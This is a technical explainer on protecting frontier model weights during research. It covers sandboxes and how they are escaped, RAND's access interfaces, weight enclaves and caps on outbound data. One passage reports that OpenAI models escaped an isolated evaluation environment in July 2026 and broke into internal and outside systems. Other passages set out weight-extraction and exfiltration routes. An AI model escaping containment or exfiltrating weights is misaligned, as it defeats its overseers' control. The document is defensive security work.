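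The safest way to save time is to have AI review everything first and keep human approval for code that touches frontier weights. Anthropic does something similar in its sensitive repositories, where Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. The AI reviewer can explain what a change does and point out the lines that read weights or send data, which might cut a 15-minute review to five minutes and the 50 hours in the example to about 17. This only works if people keep reading the code themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee.

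A company can measure both risks by planting known faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) does this for ordinary bugs by counting in how many of 174 code changes at least one of a reviewer's comments identifies the known defect. A security team could build a private set of examples that leak harmless dummy weights, some of them written by the same model that does the reviewing. The team should send these through the normal approval process without telling the human reviewers, and record separately how many the AI misses and how many the humans approve because the AI found nothing wrong.

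## Restricting what research code can do once it runs

Human and AI reviewers will both miss some malicious code. A company can instead assume that any script might be hostile and run it in a restricted runtime, which limits what the code can do. The limits can apply inside Python, around the whole Python process, or at a service that holds the model and accepts only certain requests.

### Sandboxes inside Python

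A sandbox inside Python is meant to block dangerous operations, such as opening files, while leaving the rest of the language working. Python used to have two restricted modes for this, rexec and Bastion, which *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013) calls "long dead". Victor Stinner, a Python developer, wrote pysandbox to be a more robust replacement, although colleagues said it wouldn't work.

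pysandbox ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace, the table in which Python looks up names, so the code couldn't see the surrounding program's variables. According to Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, an allowlist set which built-in functions the code could use, and a blocklist hid certain attributes of objects.

Attributes are the difficult part because they link every Python object to others, such as its class, and link a function to the variables of the module that defined it. Hostile code can start from a harmless value and follow these links to a function that the sandbox was supposed to hide. An attacker needs only one such path, so the sandbox's author has to find and block all of them, including any that a new version of Python adds.

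Stinner hoped to build pysandbox into Python once it was safe and stable, but he gave up in November 2013 and warned other developers against trying (Stinner, 2013, *The pysandbox project is broken*). The project's page now describes it as broken by design and advises people to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!" (pysandbox).

Ribbens (2016), in *Challenge*, tried again and invited other developers to break the result. This version rejected any name that began with an underscore and blocked all imports. Ribbens considered imports fundamentally unsafe because untrusted code could alter a module that the surrounding program also used. A machine learning script can't do much without imports, since it needs PyTorch.

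The sandbox in PyPy, an alternative version of Python, may have fared better. When D'Aprano (2013) asked in the pysandbox discussion whether a Python designed for sandboxing from the start would be worthwhile, Fijalkowski (2013) replied that PyPy's sandbox already worked. But it mostly follows Stinner's advice, because it runs the untrusted program in a separate process that can access files only through a trusted process outside. It also can't load the compiled libraries that PyTorch needs.

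A filter that searches scripts for dangerous function names has the same weakness as pysandbox's blocklist. It can catch careless code and point a reviewer to the right line, but it won't stop somebody trying to get past it.

Failure is also serious, because code that escapes a sandbox inside a process gets all of that process's access. NVIDIA's *Security* warns of this in Data Designer, a tool that can run text templates submitted by other users. A template that escapes its sandbox runs inside the Data Designer process. If that process held model weights, the escaped code could read them.

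### Boundaries around the process

Coghlan trusted only sandboxes that the platform enforces, such as SELinux and Linux containers. The operating-system kernel enforces these, so code inside the process can't switch them off by following links between Python objects. An ordinary container shares that kernel with everything else on the machine, so a company may want stronger isolation.

**System-call filters** limit which Linux kernel operations a process can request. DifySandbox, which runs code for the AI application platform Dify, keeps separate lists of permitted system calls for Python and Node.js. It adds a step at the start of each code file to set up the restrictions before the user's code runs (Dify). Checking the calls takes very little time. However, a filter can detect an attempt to open a file but can't read the file's name, so it can't distinguish a data set from an SSH key.

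GPU access weakens the filter further. Programs control Nvidia's driver mostly through one system call, ioctl, which carries many different commands. The filter has to allow ioctl for the GPU to work, and this exposes much of the driver to hostile code.

**Landlock**, a Linux feature also created by Salaün, fills the gap around file names by letting a program limit which folders it and its child processes can use. The program can't lift these limits later. A launcher could use Landlock to let a training job read only one data set and write only to one output folder.

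NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) says that in its OpenShell sandbox, Landlock and the system-call filter stay fully active when an agent gets a GPU. However, the GPU driver runs inside the Linux kernel, which enforces both of them, so code that exploits a flaw in the driver might be able to turn them off.

**gVisor** is a program that acts as the Linux kernel for sandboxed code. It handles most system calls itself, so hostile code has much less contact with the real kernel. Google Cloud's GKE Sandbox uses it to protect machines from untrusted containers.

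For GPU work, gVisor forwards a job's driver commands to the real Nvidia driver on the host. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that applications can run unmodified, but only with certain driver versions, so a company may have to delay a driver upgrade. Google Cloud says the sandbox still protects against flaws in the Linux kernel but not against all flaws in Nvidia's driver. It also advises against letting several sandboxes take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists extra isolation between GPU jobs as outside the project's goals.

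gVisor calls its overhead negligible and its GPU performance "near-native" (gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*). This is plausible for the main part of a training job, which hands work to the GPU through shared memory without a system call each time. Loading data is another matter. If gVisor added 20 microseconds to each system call, a job that made 100 calls a second would lose 0.2 percent of its time, but one that read many small files and made 10,000 calls a second would lose 20 percent. Those figures are only an illustration, so a company should time its own jobs, including the data loading.

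**Small virtual machines**, or microVMs, give each job its own operating-system kernel and use the processor's hardware to isolate the job from the host. An intruder who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

A virtual machine that needs a GPU is usually given a whole one and runs its own copy of the driver. A driver flaw then exposes the virtual machine instead of the host, which makes this a stronger boundary than gVisor for GPU work. No other job can use the GPU while it is attached, and the host has to clear the GPU's memory before the next job. Most sandbox platforms still support only ordinary processors, according to Northflank, which sells sandboxes.

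Starting the virtual machine accounts for most of the extra time. A few seconds hardly matter in a ten-hour training run, but they add up for a coding agent that starts a fresh sandbox for each of a thousand short commands. gVisor suits the agent better because it has no virtual hardware to set up.

The GPU driver deserves attention whichever boundary a company chooses. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes two 2024 flaws in Nvidia's software for giving containers access to GPUs. They let a malicious container image break out onto the host. Edera also complains that clusters load Nvidia's driver modules on every machine, even those that never run a GPU job. Edera sells an isolation product, so it has reason to stress the danger, but removing the driver from machines without GPUs has no downside.

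All four boundaries protect the host, its credentials and other people's jobs, but they don't protect weights that are inside the sandbox with hostile code. If a researcher loads a frontier model in a small virtual machine, code running there can still read every weight, and only a limit on what leaves the virtual machine would stop that code from sending them out. These boundaries are therefore best for running unreviewed code on machines that don't hold frontier weights. RAND similarly requires at SL3 that devices storing weights not run less secure applications.

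### RAND's interface A

If researchers' code never runs beside the weights, it can't read them directly. Interface A, one of RAND's options for SL3, allows access to the weights only through a few services that the security team has certified as difficult to use for extracting the model.

Ordinary users send text and get back tokens, or logits, the scores from which a model chooses its next token. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), RAND suggests giving trusted researchers two further services. Someone who wanted to test a new loss function would use them like this:

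1. The researcher's machine sends embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.
2. The forward-pass service runs the model on them and returns the results from its final layer.
3. The researcher's own code calculates the loss. It also works out the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each of those results changed slightly.
4. The researcher's machine sends the gradients to the backward-pass service.
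5. That service works back through the model and returns the gradients for the original embeddings.

The researcher can use any loss function, because it runs on a machine without the weights. RAND's warning about loss functions applies to a service that accepts one, runs it with the model and returns the loss.

The gradients in step 5 let a researcher search for inputs that cause a particular behavior. Fine-tuning also requires changing the weights, a step RAND doesn't describe. The backward-pass service could presumably update the weights itself and return only a confirmation.

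### Why certifying a service is difficult

How dangerous a service is depends partly on its speed. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight. Using it to copy a model with a trillion weights would require a trillion calls, which would take about 32 years at 1,000 calls a second but less than 12 days at a million. A certified service therefore also needs a limit on its total output.

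Some services reveal much more with each call. Suppose one applied a single layer of a model, which multiplies an input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

```
y = Wx
```

If a user sends a vector with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, *y* is the first column of *W*. Moving the 1 to the second position gives the second column, and so on. With 10,000 requests, a user could extract all 100 million weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs.

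RAND's forward-pass service is safer because a request must pass through the whole model, with its many layers and steps that aren't simple multiplication. It still isn't automatically safe, and RAND cites an attack in which Carlini and colleagues stole part of a production language model.

The forward-pass service also returns far more data than a chatbot. If the final layer produces 10,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, a 2,000-token input returns 40 megabytes, while 2,000 tokens of text take up about 8 kilobytes. A company could shrink the results by returning only the numbers for the tokens the experiment needs, often just the last one.

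### NNsight and remote experiments

Interface A covers only a model's inputs and outputs, but interpretability researchers need to see and change the computation in between. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service led by Northeastern University, lets them do this remotely. It hosts open models such as Llama-3.1-405B (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*), and researchers write their experiments with the Python library NNsight.

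An experiment can be very short. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe one that raises three internal values in a small Llama model, which makes it complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". In outline, the code looks like this:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    layer.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    answer = model.output.save()
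```

The first line sends the experiment to NDIF. The second sets the three values to 10 at the last token, and the third marks the result with `save`. NDIF returns only what a researcher has marked this way, so `save` is a natural place to enforce an output limit.

In the 2024 design, NNsight recorded each operation, such as reading a layer or adding two arrays, in a graph that also showed where the experiment connected to the model. It sent NDIF this graph as JSON, a text format for data, instead of sending the Python code. NDIF then ran the listed operations alongside the model's own. NNsight covered all 217 of PyTorch's basic array operations, so researchers could still compute gradients, change attention or write training loops.

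Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own researchers, which let them attach arbitrary code to a model. That made it unsafe for users to share one copy of a model, so each Garçon user needed a separate one. On NDIF, many researchers can use the same copy.

In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, sharing also made experiments faster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A researcher with a dedicated machine had to wait for the model to load, which took longer for larger models. NDIF already had the model in memory and added a roughly constant delay for communication. A narrow interface can thus make large-model research easier, although researchers may have to wait when many of them use the service at once.

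### Ordinary Python returns

NNsight has since moved away from the graph. According to its guide for AI agents, the library now compiles the code inside the block and runs it directly (NNsight). Researchers can print values and use ordinary `if` statements, which makes experiments much easier to write. In version 0.8.4, from November 2026, they can write "ordinary Python" against any internal value (NNsight).

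The documentation for remote runs lists the permitted Python modules (NNsight). Such a list is another filter inside the language, so given pysandbox's history, NDIF would also need a strong boundary around the process that runs the code. For the same reason, a company with secret weights should copy the 2024 design, in which the server receives a list of operations to check before anything runs.

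Even that design wouldn't be ready to protect a secret model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe companies could use it for proprietary models, and they note that users work with a copy of the parameters instead of the originals. This stops one researcher from changing the model for everybody else, but it doesn't keep the weights secret, since a copy is just as useful to a thief. Secrecy isn't a concern for most of NDIF's models because anyone can already download them.

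A company would have to block access to the weights and decide what each kind of study can return:

| Study | What the researcher does | What the service could return |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copies internal values from one prompt's run into another | The change in the model's answer |
| Ablation | Sets part of the model to zero | The change in the model's answer |
| Steering | Adds a vector to a layer to encourage some behavior | The generated text |
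| Logit lens | Applies the final layer to values from the middle of the model | The most likely word at each layer |

An activation patching example in NNsight's guide copies internal values from a run about the footballer Megan Rapinoe into a run about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal. One word of output is enough to show whether the model then names a different sport. Calculating the answer on the server also avoids sending large arrays over the network, which helped NDIF outperform Petals, a rival system that sends such arrays to the researcher's machine.

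The logit lens needs more care because NNsight lets researchers apply the final layer to any vector. That layer is mostly one matrix multiplication, so sending it vectors that are all zeros except for a single 1 would reveal its weights one column at a time, as in the earlier example. A safer service would apply the layer only to values the model produced itself, and return the top few words without their scores.

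Some studies need more than small results. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's internal values into understandable features. Training one on a billion tokens, at 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would take 20 terabytes of data, which could be larger than the model's own weights. The company would have to offer autoencoder training as a service that runs next to the model, and decide whether the finished autoencoder may leave.

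### Choosing between them

| Restriction | Research it permits | What an intruder can attack | Engineering cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside Python | Simple scripts that don't need PyTorch | The whole language, then everything in the process | Low at first, with constant repairs |
| Boundary around the process | Almost anything, including new GPU kernels | The boundary, the GPU driver and any weights inside | Moderate, because the tools exist |
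| Narrow interface | Only the operations it offers | Each operation, and combinations of them | High, because somebody has to design and review every operation |

The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern $9 million to establish NDIF (NSF). The grant also pays for research, and an AI company that already runs its own model servers could probably build a basic interface for less. The company would still need engineers to add operations as research changes. Under RAND's SL4 rule, each change to the interface would wait at least 24 hours for approval.

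For frontier models, the best arrangement combines a narrow interface with a process boundary, each on a different machine. Researchers' code runs in a small virtual machine or gVisor sandbox that holds no weights, and sends requests to the interface on the weight server. Researchers can change their code freely, and only new interface operations need a security review.

The company should record the experiments that researchers couldn't express through the interface. If many of them need the same missing operation, adding it is probably worth the review. If a one-off experiment doesn't justify that work, the company has to either run it on a smaller model or allow arbitrary code beside the weights under a strict output limit.

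## Separating frontier weights from everyday experiments

Researchers can safely run arbitrary code on a smaller model only if that code can't reach the frontier weights. A company can ensure this by dividing its systems into research tiers, which are separate environments with their own rules about which models and code they may hold.

The simplest design has two tiers. In the small-model tier, researchers run whatever code they like, in notebooks or through AI agents, without waiting for review. The frontier weights are in a weight enclave, an isolated environment that runs only signed code. When an experiment is ready for the frontier model, the researcher submits the code for testing, review and signing. The enclave then runs it and returns the results, but the weights never move to the small-model tier.

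The company also has to decide which models belong in the enclave. Size alone is a poor guide, because a small model trained to imitate a frontier model may have many of the same abilities. Thiergart and colleagues, in their draft standard for SL5, let each company set its own capability thresholds and call the models that pass them "covered models". Fine-tuned copies and late training checkpoints of a covered model need the same protection, because they would be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

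### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Under the draft, training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability work on covered models takes place inside weight enclaves. Code must be tested and signed before it enters, and the testing must suit the attacker SL5 assumes, an operation with the strength of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft also bans interactive coding environments from enclaves, which rules out notebooks and Python prompts.

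The enclaves sit inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet. On this outer network, researchers can prototype quickly and run code that hasn't been through full human review. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI to write much of this code, because they have in mind a company close to automating its own research. A covered model in the enclave designs an experiment, and the code runs outside on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The covered model can also send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. Lower-risk models also stay outside the enclaves.

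The outer network's controls are looser, but still strict. Every machine on it has to be in a physically hardened area that allows no wireless devices. Data from outside stays in a staging area until the company has screened it for content meant to sabotage or hijack AI models, so a researcher used to installing a new package in ten seconds would notice the delay. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best screening available can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

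Each enclave must fit within one facility, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Large transfers must go on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

All of this could change, because the document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1) that the task force expects to revise significantly. It concentrates on measures that companies must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It requires code to be tested before entering an enclave, but gives little guidance on what tests for research code should look for. It also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

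### RAND's isolated network

Interface C, another of RAND's options for SL3, takes almost the opposite approach. Engineers can run any code beside the weights and see unlimited output, as long as the computer or network has no outside connections. The company disables USB and Bluetooth, and security staff make sure that no storage device enters or leaves the room.

This approach relies on people being unable to carry much data in their heads or on paper. RAND calls it promising for the most flexible work, but expects it to cost more and be harder to scale. RAND also warns that hidden electronics may become harder to find.

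An enclave needs stricter rules on code because hostile code inside it could send data out through its link to the outer network. Interface C has no such link, and the main danger there is someone walking out with a drive. Against SL5 attackers, even a room without a network may leak data. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks for covered models, partly because an advanced AI model might be able to send signals through electromagnetic emissions.

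RAND's SL5 proposals include an isolated network for training and for research that uses the weights directly, such as some interpretability work. But SL5 also keeps every SL4 control, including strict allowlisting. Researchers at a company that starts with interface C may therefore lose the freedom to run any code they like as security rises.

RAND also limits how many people can have each type of access at SL3:

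| Type of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running arbitrary code beside the weights, with limited output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

In the earlier example of a company with 200 researchers, at least 150 could not use the isolated network. They would have to give their code to someone who could, or use a narrower interface.

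The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about such limits. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. A head count also leaves out AI agents. If each of the 50 people can start 20 agents under their own account, 1,000 agents could be running code beside the weights, so the company should count and limit automated accounts too.

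### Which research needs frontier weights

Many experiments need a frontier model only at the end, and some need only its answers.

| Research | What researchers can do without frontier weights | What requires them |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture tests | Train small models with the old and new designs | A final test at full scale |
| Scaling studies | Train a series of models of increasing size | The largest models in the series |
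| Reinforcement learning | Write tasks, debug the training code and try out reward rules | Training the frontier model itself |
| Interpretability | Develop a method and test it on small models | Checking whether a finding holds in the frontier model |
| Safety evaluation | Write the tests and put questions to the frontier model through an interface | Tests that fine-tune the model or read its internal values |

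Architecture tests are the easiest to separate, because the researcher trains new models from scratch and doesn't need existing weights. A full-scale test creates new frontier weights, so it should run in an enclave from the start.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to separate from the weights. When a model learns to program, the training system runs the code it writes to score it. Nobody can sign each program in advance, so under the draft's rules those programs should run on confined machines outside the enclave. A million attempts a day, with 4 kilobytes of code each, would send about 4 gigabytes across the boundary daily, which would count against the enclave's output limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving systems that exchange a lot of data into the enclave, but that would put unsigned code beside the weights. The draft doesn't directly address this conflict.

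Interpretability workflows built on the popular tools that give full access to the weights meet none of RAND's three SL3 interface options. Researchers can keep using these tools on small models. For the enclave, the company has to either write versions that return only a summary or confine the ordinary tools to an isolated network.

### How well small experiments predict large ones

The small-model tier saves time only if its results usually hold for larger models. The evidence is encouraging for choosing training data. *DataDecide* (2025) compared models trained on 25 collections of text. In about 80 percent of comparisons between two collections, the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. None of the eight more elaborate forecasting methods it tested predicted better for the same amount of computing.

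The choice of measurement also matters because small models may fail nearly every question on a hard test, making them look equally bad. DataDecide found that continuous measures, based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, gave a much clearer signal and let small models predict results on several common benchmarks more than 80 percent of the time, using 0.01 percent of the computing power needed at the larger size.

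An 80 percent success rate is less reassuring when a project depends on a series of decisions. If there are three and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is about 51 percent. DataDecide's larger models also had only about seven times as many parameters as its 150-million-parameter ones. A trillion-parameter model would be about 1,000 times the size of those larger models.

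Forecasts of a model's abilities are less reliable than forecasts of its pretraining loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably, and that models with almost the same loss can perform quite differently. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates in general hard to reproduce, and those based on small models unreliable.

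Some abilities don't show up in small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on certain benchmarks, models do no better than chance until developers train them with a lot of computing power. Performance can also get worse with size before it improves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that results from small models can't predict those from large ones in these cases, because the trend among small models doesn't continue among larger ones.

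Most of this evidence concerns pretraining and benchmark scores. It doesn't help much in predicting whether a feature inside a small model also exists in a frontier model, or whether a reward rule that works on a small model will lead a larger one to cheat.

Researchers can reduce the risk by repeating an experiment at several model sizes before they ask for enclave time. If an effect shrinks steadily as models grow, it may not be worth testing on the frontier model. These runs won't reveal a sudden change at a size they haven't tried, so the company should keep some enclave capacity for early tests of ideas that can't be settled with small models. Otherwise researchers will be tempted to study only effects that appear in small models.

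### One interpretability project, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers of a model recognise that a prompt is a test. The figures below are illustrative.

1. **Exploration.** In the small-model tier, the researcher opens a notebook and loads a model with 1 billion parameters. They write 400 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt looks like a test and the other like a real request. Activation patching suggests that the middle layers matter most.
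2. **Larger models.** The researcher repeats the experiment on lower-risk models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The effect holds, so the frontier model is worth trying.
3. **From notebook to script.** The researcher rewrites the notebook as a script. Its settings include a permitted range of layers and a fixed list of measurements.
4. **Rehearsal.** An engineer runs the script on a dummy model that has the frontier model's structure but random weights. This catches wrong layer names and memory errors. The dummy belongs on a protected machine outside the enclave, because the structure of the frontier model may itself be secret.
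5. **Review and signing.** The researcher submits the exact commit, the prompts and the settings. A reviewer checks which internal values the script reads and what it returns. The approval service then signs the whole package.
6. **The enclave run.** The enclave checks the signature and runs the job. The researcher can't log in, change the code or inspect the model while it runs.
7. **Release of the results.** The script averages the effect over all 400 pairs and returns one number for each of the model's 100 layers. A separate program confirms that the file contains 100 numbers and nothing else, then sends it to the researcher.

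The averaging in step 7 greatly reduces the amount of data that leaves. If each layer holds 10,000 two-byte values per token, the raw values for one token from each of 400 prompts would take up 800 megabytes. The 100 averages fit in less than a kilobyte. The researcher should still keep the averages on the protected network, because the SL5 draft treats a covered model's outputs as sensitive. An attacker who collected enough outputs could train a copy of the model or learn how it works.

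When a run fails, the enclave should return only the type of error and the line number, because an ordinary Python error message can include values from the program's memory. This makes faults harder to diagnose, which is another reason to test code on the dummy model first.

If review and queueing take one working day, ten rounds of this experiment would take two weeks. The approved range of layers avoids some of those rounds, but a surprising result often requires a measurement nobody planned, which means returning to step 3. For the few projects where this happens constantly, RAND's isolated network may be the better choice if the company accepts SL3 protection.

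### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated evaluation environment and into the company's internal research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the changes that followed.

OpenAI is moving work that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes. It is doing the same with software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output, even if that software was never meant to run the output as code. It has also added network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service doesn't by itself give an attacker access to the internet or another internal network. It is tightening access to model weights and building automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on these boundaries.

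OpenAI now requires a separate system to check the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and evaluations where the model can use tools. For the more capable Astra models, the rule also covers any other use with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

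OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into an outside company's systems. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It has not published comparable evidence on how well the new sandboxes contain models.

The changes have delayed OpenAI's work. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Some research was slowly resuming, while other work needed further upgrades. Before starting the large run, OpenAI was using smaller ones to check the models' behavior and its own safeguards.

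A company with separate tiers should look for services that connect them, such as a package store, login system, job scheduler or shared disk. Code confined to a small-model machine can still attack any service it is allowed to contact. If that service also has access to the enclave, compromising it could give the code a route into the enclave. The safest arrangement is to give the enclave its own copy of each service and send it approved packages on a schedule, so it never has to fetch anything from the small-model tier.

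### The secrets that stay outside the enclave

Moving the weights into an enclave leaves much of a company's research knowledge outside. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report published in July, examines how to protect that knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new architecture or a more efficient training method. Researchers develop many of these on small models, so the insights end up in the tier with the weakest controls on code.

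Such insights can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which a thief can use immediately, a stolen training method requires computers, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model.

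Separating insights is harder than separating weights because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartments, which limit each project's details to the people who need them. They propose five insight security levels to match RAND's five levels for weights:

| Insight level | How compartments work |
|---|---|
| 1 | No specific requirement |
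| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | The company defines formal compartments, labels documents and enforces access through its login systems |
| 4 | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, even from privileged users |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and level 2 for insights, which could suit a company that thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. This combination would also preserve most of the freedom of the small-model tier. Insight protection starts to slow everyday work noticeably at level 3, and level 5 would be especially disruptive for AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas. The 20 experts in the study broadly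 agreed that compartments are needed but disagreed on whether the strictest measures are worthwhile.

An AI agent that can search the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another, so each agent should have access only to the compartments of the person using it. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that don't run locally.

The SL5 draft also protects research and software that could help an attacker build a comparable model, and it keeps the whole outer network off the internet. An ordinary small-model tier with internet access lacks that isolation, and a limit on outgoing data wouldn't make up for it, because an idea that took a year to develop may fit in a short email.

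## Limiting how much data arbitrary code can carry out

A frontier model's weights are so large that a company can protect them by capping how much data leaves, while still letting unapproved code run beside them. With a low enough cap, even code written to steal the model would need decades to get it out.

A cap on outbound data works regardless of how the code got in or what it does. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB. The cap is therefore a useful fallback for experiments that need a frontier model and can't be run through a narrow interface.

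### RAND's interface B

Interface B is the SL3 option in which authorised researchers run arbitrary code on a server that holds the weights. In RAND's example, the server has two connections, one through which researchers upload code and data and which carries nothing out, and one that sends out results at no more than 400 KB an hour. RAND suggests keeping total yearly output below a limit such as 1 percent of the size of the weights.

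With a cap on how much data can leave the server, nobody has to review or sign the code, so researchers can change it as often as they like. The company has to protect the cap instead. A separate device should count the outgoing data, because hostile code that took over the server could falsify the server's own count.

That device has to count everything that leaves, including error messages and program logs. Hostile code could get around the cap through a backup service or monitoring tool that has its own network connection.

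### How long a theft would take

The basic calculation is a single division:

```
time to extract = effective model size / total permitted output rate
```

The effective size is the smallest amount of data that would still give a thief a useful model. It is smaller than the file for two main reasons:

- **Lower precision.** Many models use 16 bits for each weight, but a copy with 4 bits per weight still performs decently. It takes up a quarter of the space.
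- **Partial copies.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. RAND warns that stealing, say, 25 percent of such a model might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities.

RAND expects thieves to find further ways to shrink a model, so it advises companies to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, and preferably less. A factor of ten already looks too low, because keeping a quarter of the weights at a quarter of the precision shrinks a model to one-sixteenth of its original size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. Their main tests used models with only 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they found signs that larger models are easier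 to shrink.

The permitted output rate has to cover the combined output of all machines that hold a copy of the model. If 20 sites each allow 5 percent of the model to leave per year, an intruder with access to all of them could take a different part from each and have the whole model within a year.

A slow theft also gives the company more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a five-week theft has about a 70 percent chance of going undetected, while a five-month theft has about a 22 percent chance.

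### RAND's figures for a 1 TB model

RAND gives two example limits with very different results. The first, 400 KB an hour, is very strict for a 1 TB model. A server sending out data at that rate all year releases about 3.5 GB, or 0.35 percent of the model.

The second example gives each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB and limits the number of accounts to, say, 50. Together those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the model, while RAND's example ceiling is 1 percent. Elsewhere, RAND allows up to 100 people this type of access, and 100 quotas would total more than the whole model each year.

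The table shows how long a theft would take under each limit, assuming that the original file uses 16 bits per weight:

| What the thief needs | Size | One server at 400 KB an hour | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 1 TB | 285 years | 20 months |
| A 4-bit copy | 250 GB | 71 years | 5 months |
| One-tenth of the file, RAND's minimum margin | 100 GB | 29 years | 2 months |
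| A quarter of a 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 5 weeks |

The server's annual output is 1.4 percent of the 4-bit copy, so even the stricter example slightly exceeds the 1 percent ceiling. Each year, the 50 accounts could take out 240 percent of the 4-bit copy, or more than two complete copies.

The last column assumes that an intruder controls all 50 accounts. Taking over the accounts one at a time would be difficult, but an intruder who took over the system that enforces the quotas could use all of them at once. The company therefore needs a cap on the total as well as a quota for each person.

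RAND's figures also appear to contain an error. RAND says a researcher limited to 400 KB an hour can read no more than "about 100 bits per second", but 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second. An engineer who used the figure in bits would build a cap about nine times stricter than intended, which would be safe but would frustrate researchers.

A company that wants to limit outbound data to 1 percent of the model's size per year should divide that total among its researchers. For a 1 TB model, the total is 10 GB a year, or about 17 MB a month for each of 50 researchers. With RAND's tenfold margin, each would get 1.7 MB a month, which is enough for a lot of numbers but very few images.

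### The hardware limit at SL4

At SL3, the cap applies only to researchers who use interface B. At SL4, it covers every continuous connection between the protected system and the outside world, including the one that sends answers to customers. RAND's example ceiling for these connections combined is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but it says more research is needed to set the figure accurately.

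The limit also has to be in hardware, because an SL4 attacker may be able to take over any software that enforces it. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth. For example, a link fixed at 9,600 bits per second can't carry more than about 38 GB a year, whatever software runs at either end.

A slow cable is less convenient than a quota, which lets a researcher save up an allowance and receive a large file at once. The cable's unused capacity from a quiet night is lost, so results may have to queue on a busy morning.

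The experts RAND interviewed had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought companies could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would cause severe harm.

Whether a limit on output is practical probably depends on what the server does. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year allows about 1,600 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is 400 tokens per second shared among all users. The limit would hardly affect a research server that returns a few averages, but a chatbot with millions of users couldn't operate under it.

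Customer-facing services can reduce the problem by compressing their answers, since text is generally easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes putting a less capable model between the customer and the most capable model. The less capable model writes the full answer and asks the other only short questions, so very little data has to leave the most protected system.

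A looser cap can still help. Greenblatt (2024) argues in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that if a thief needs a substantial share of a server's outgoing bandwidth, getting that share may be a serious obstacle.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a hardware cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave but doesn't set a number. Each company has to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

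### Anthropic's egress controls

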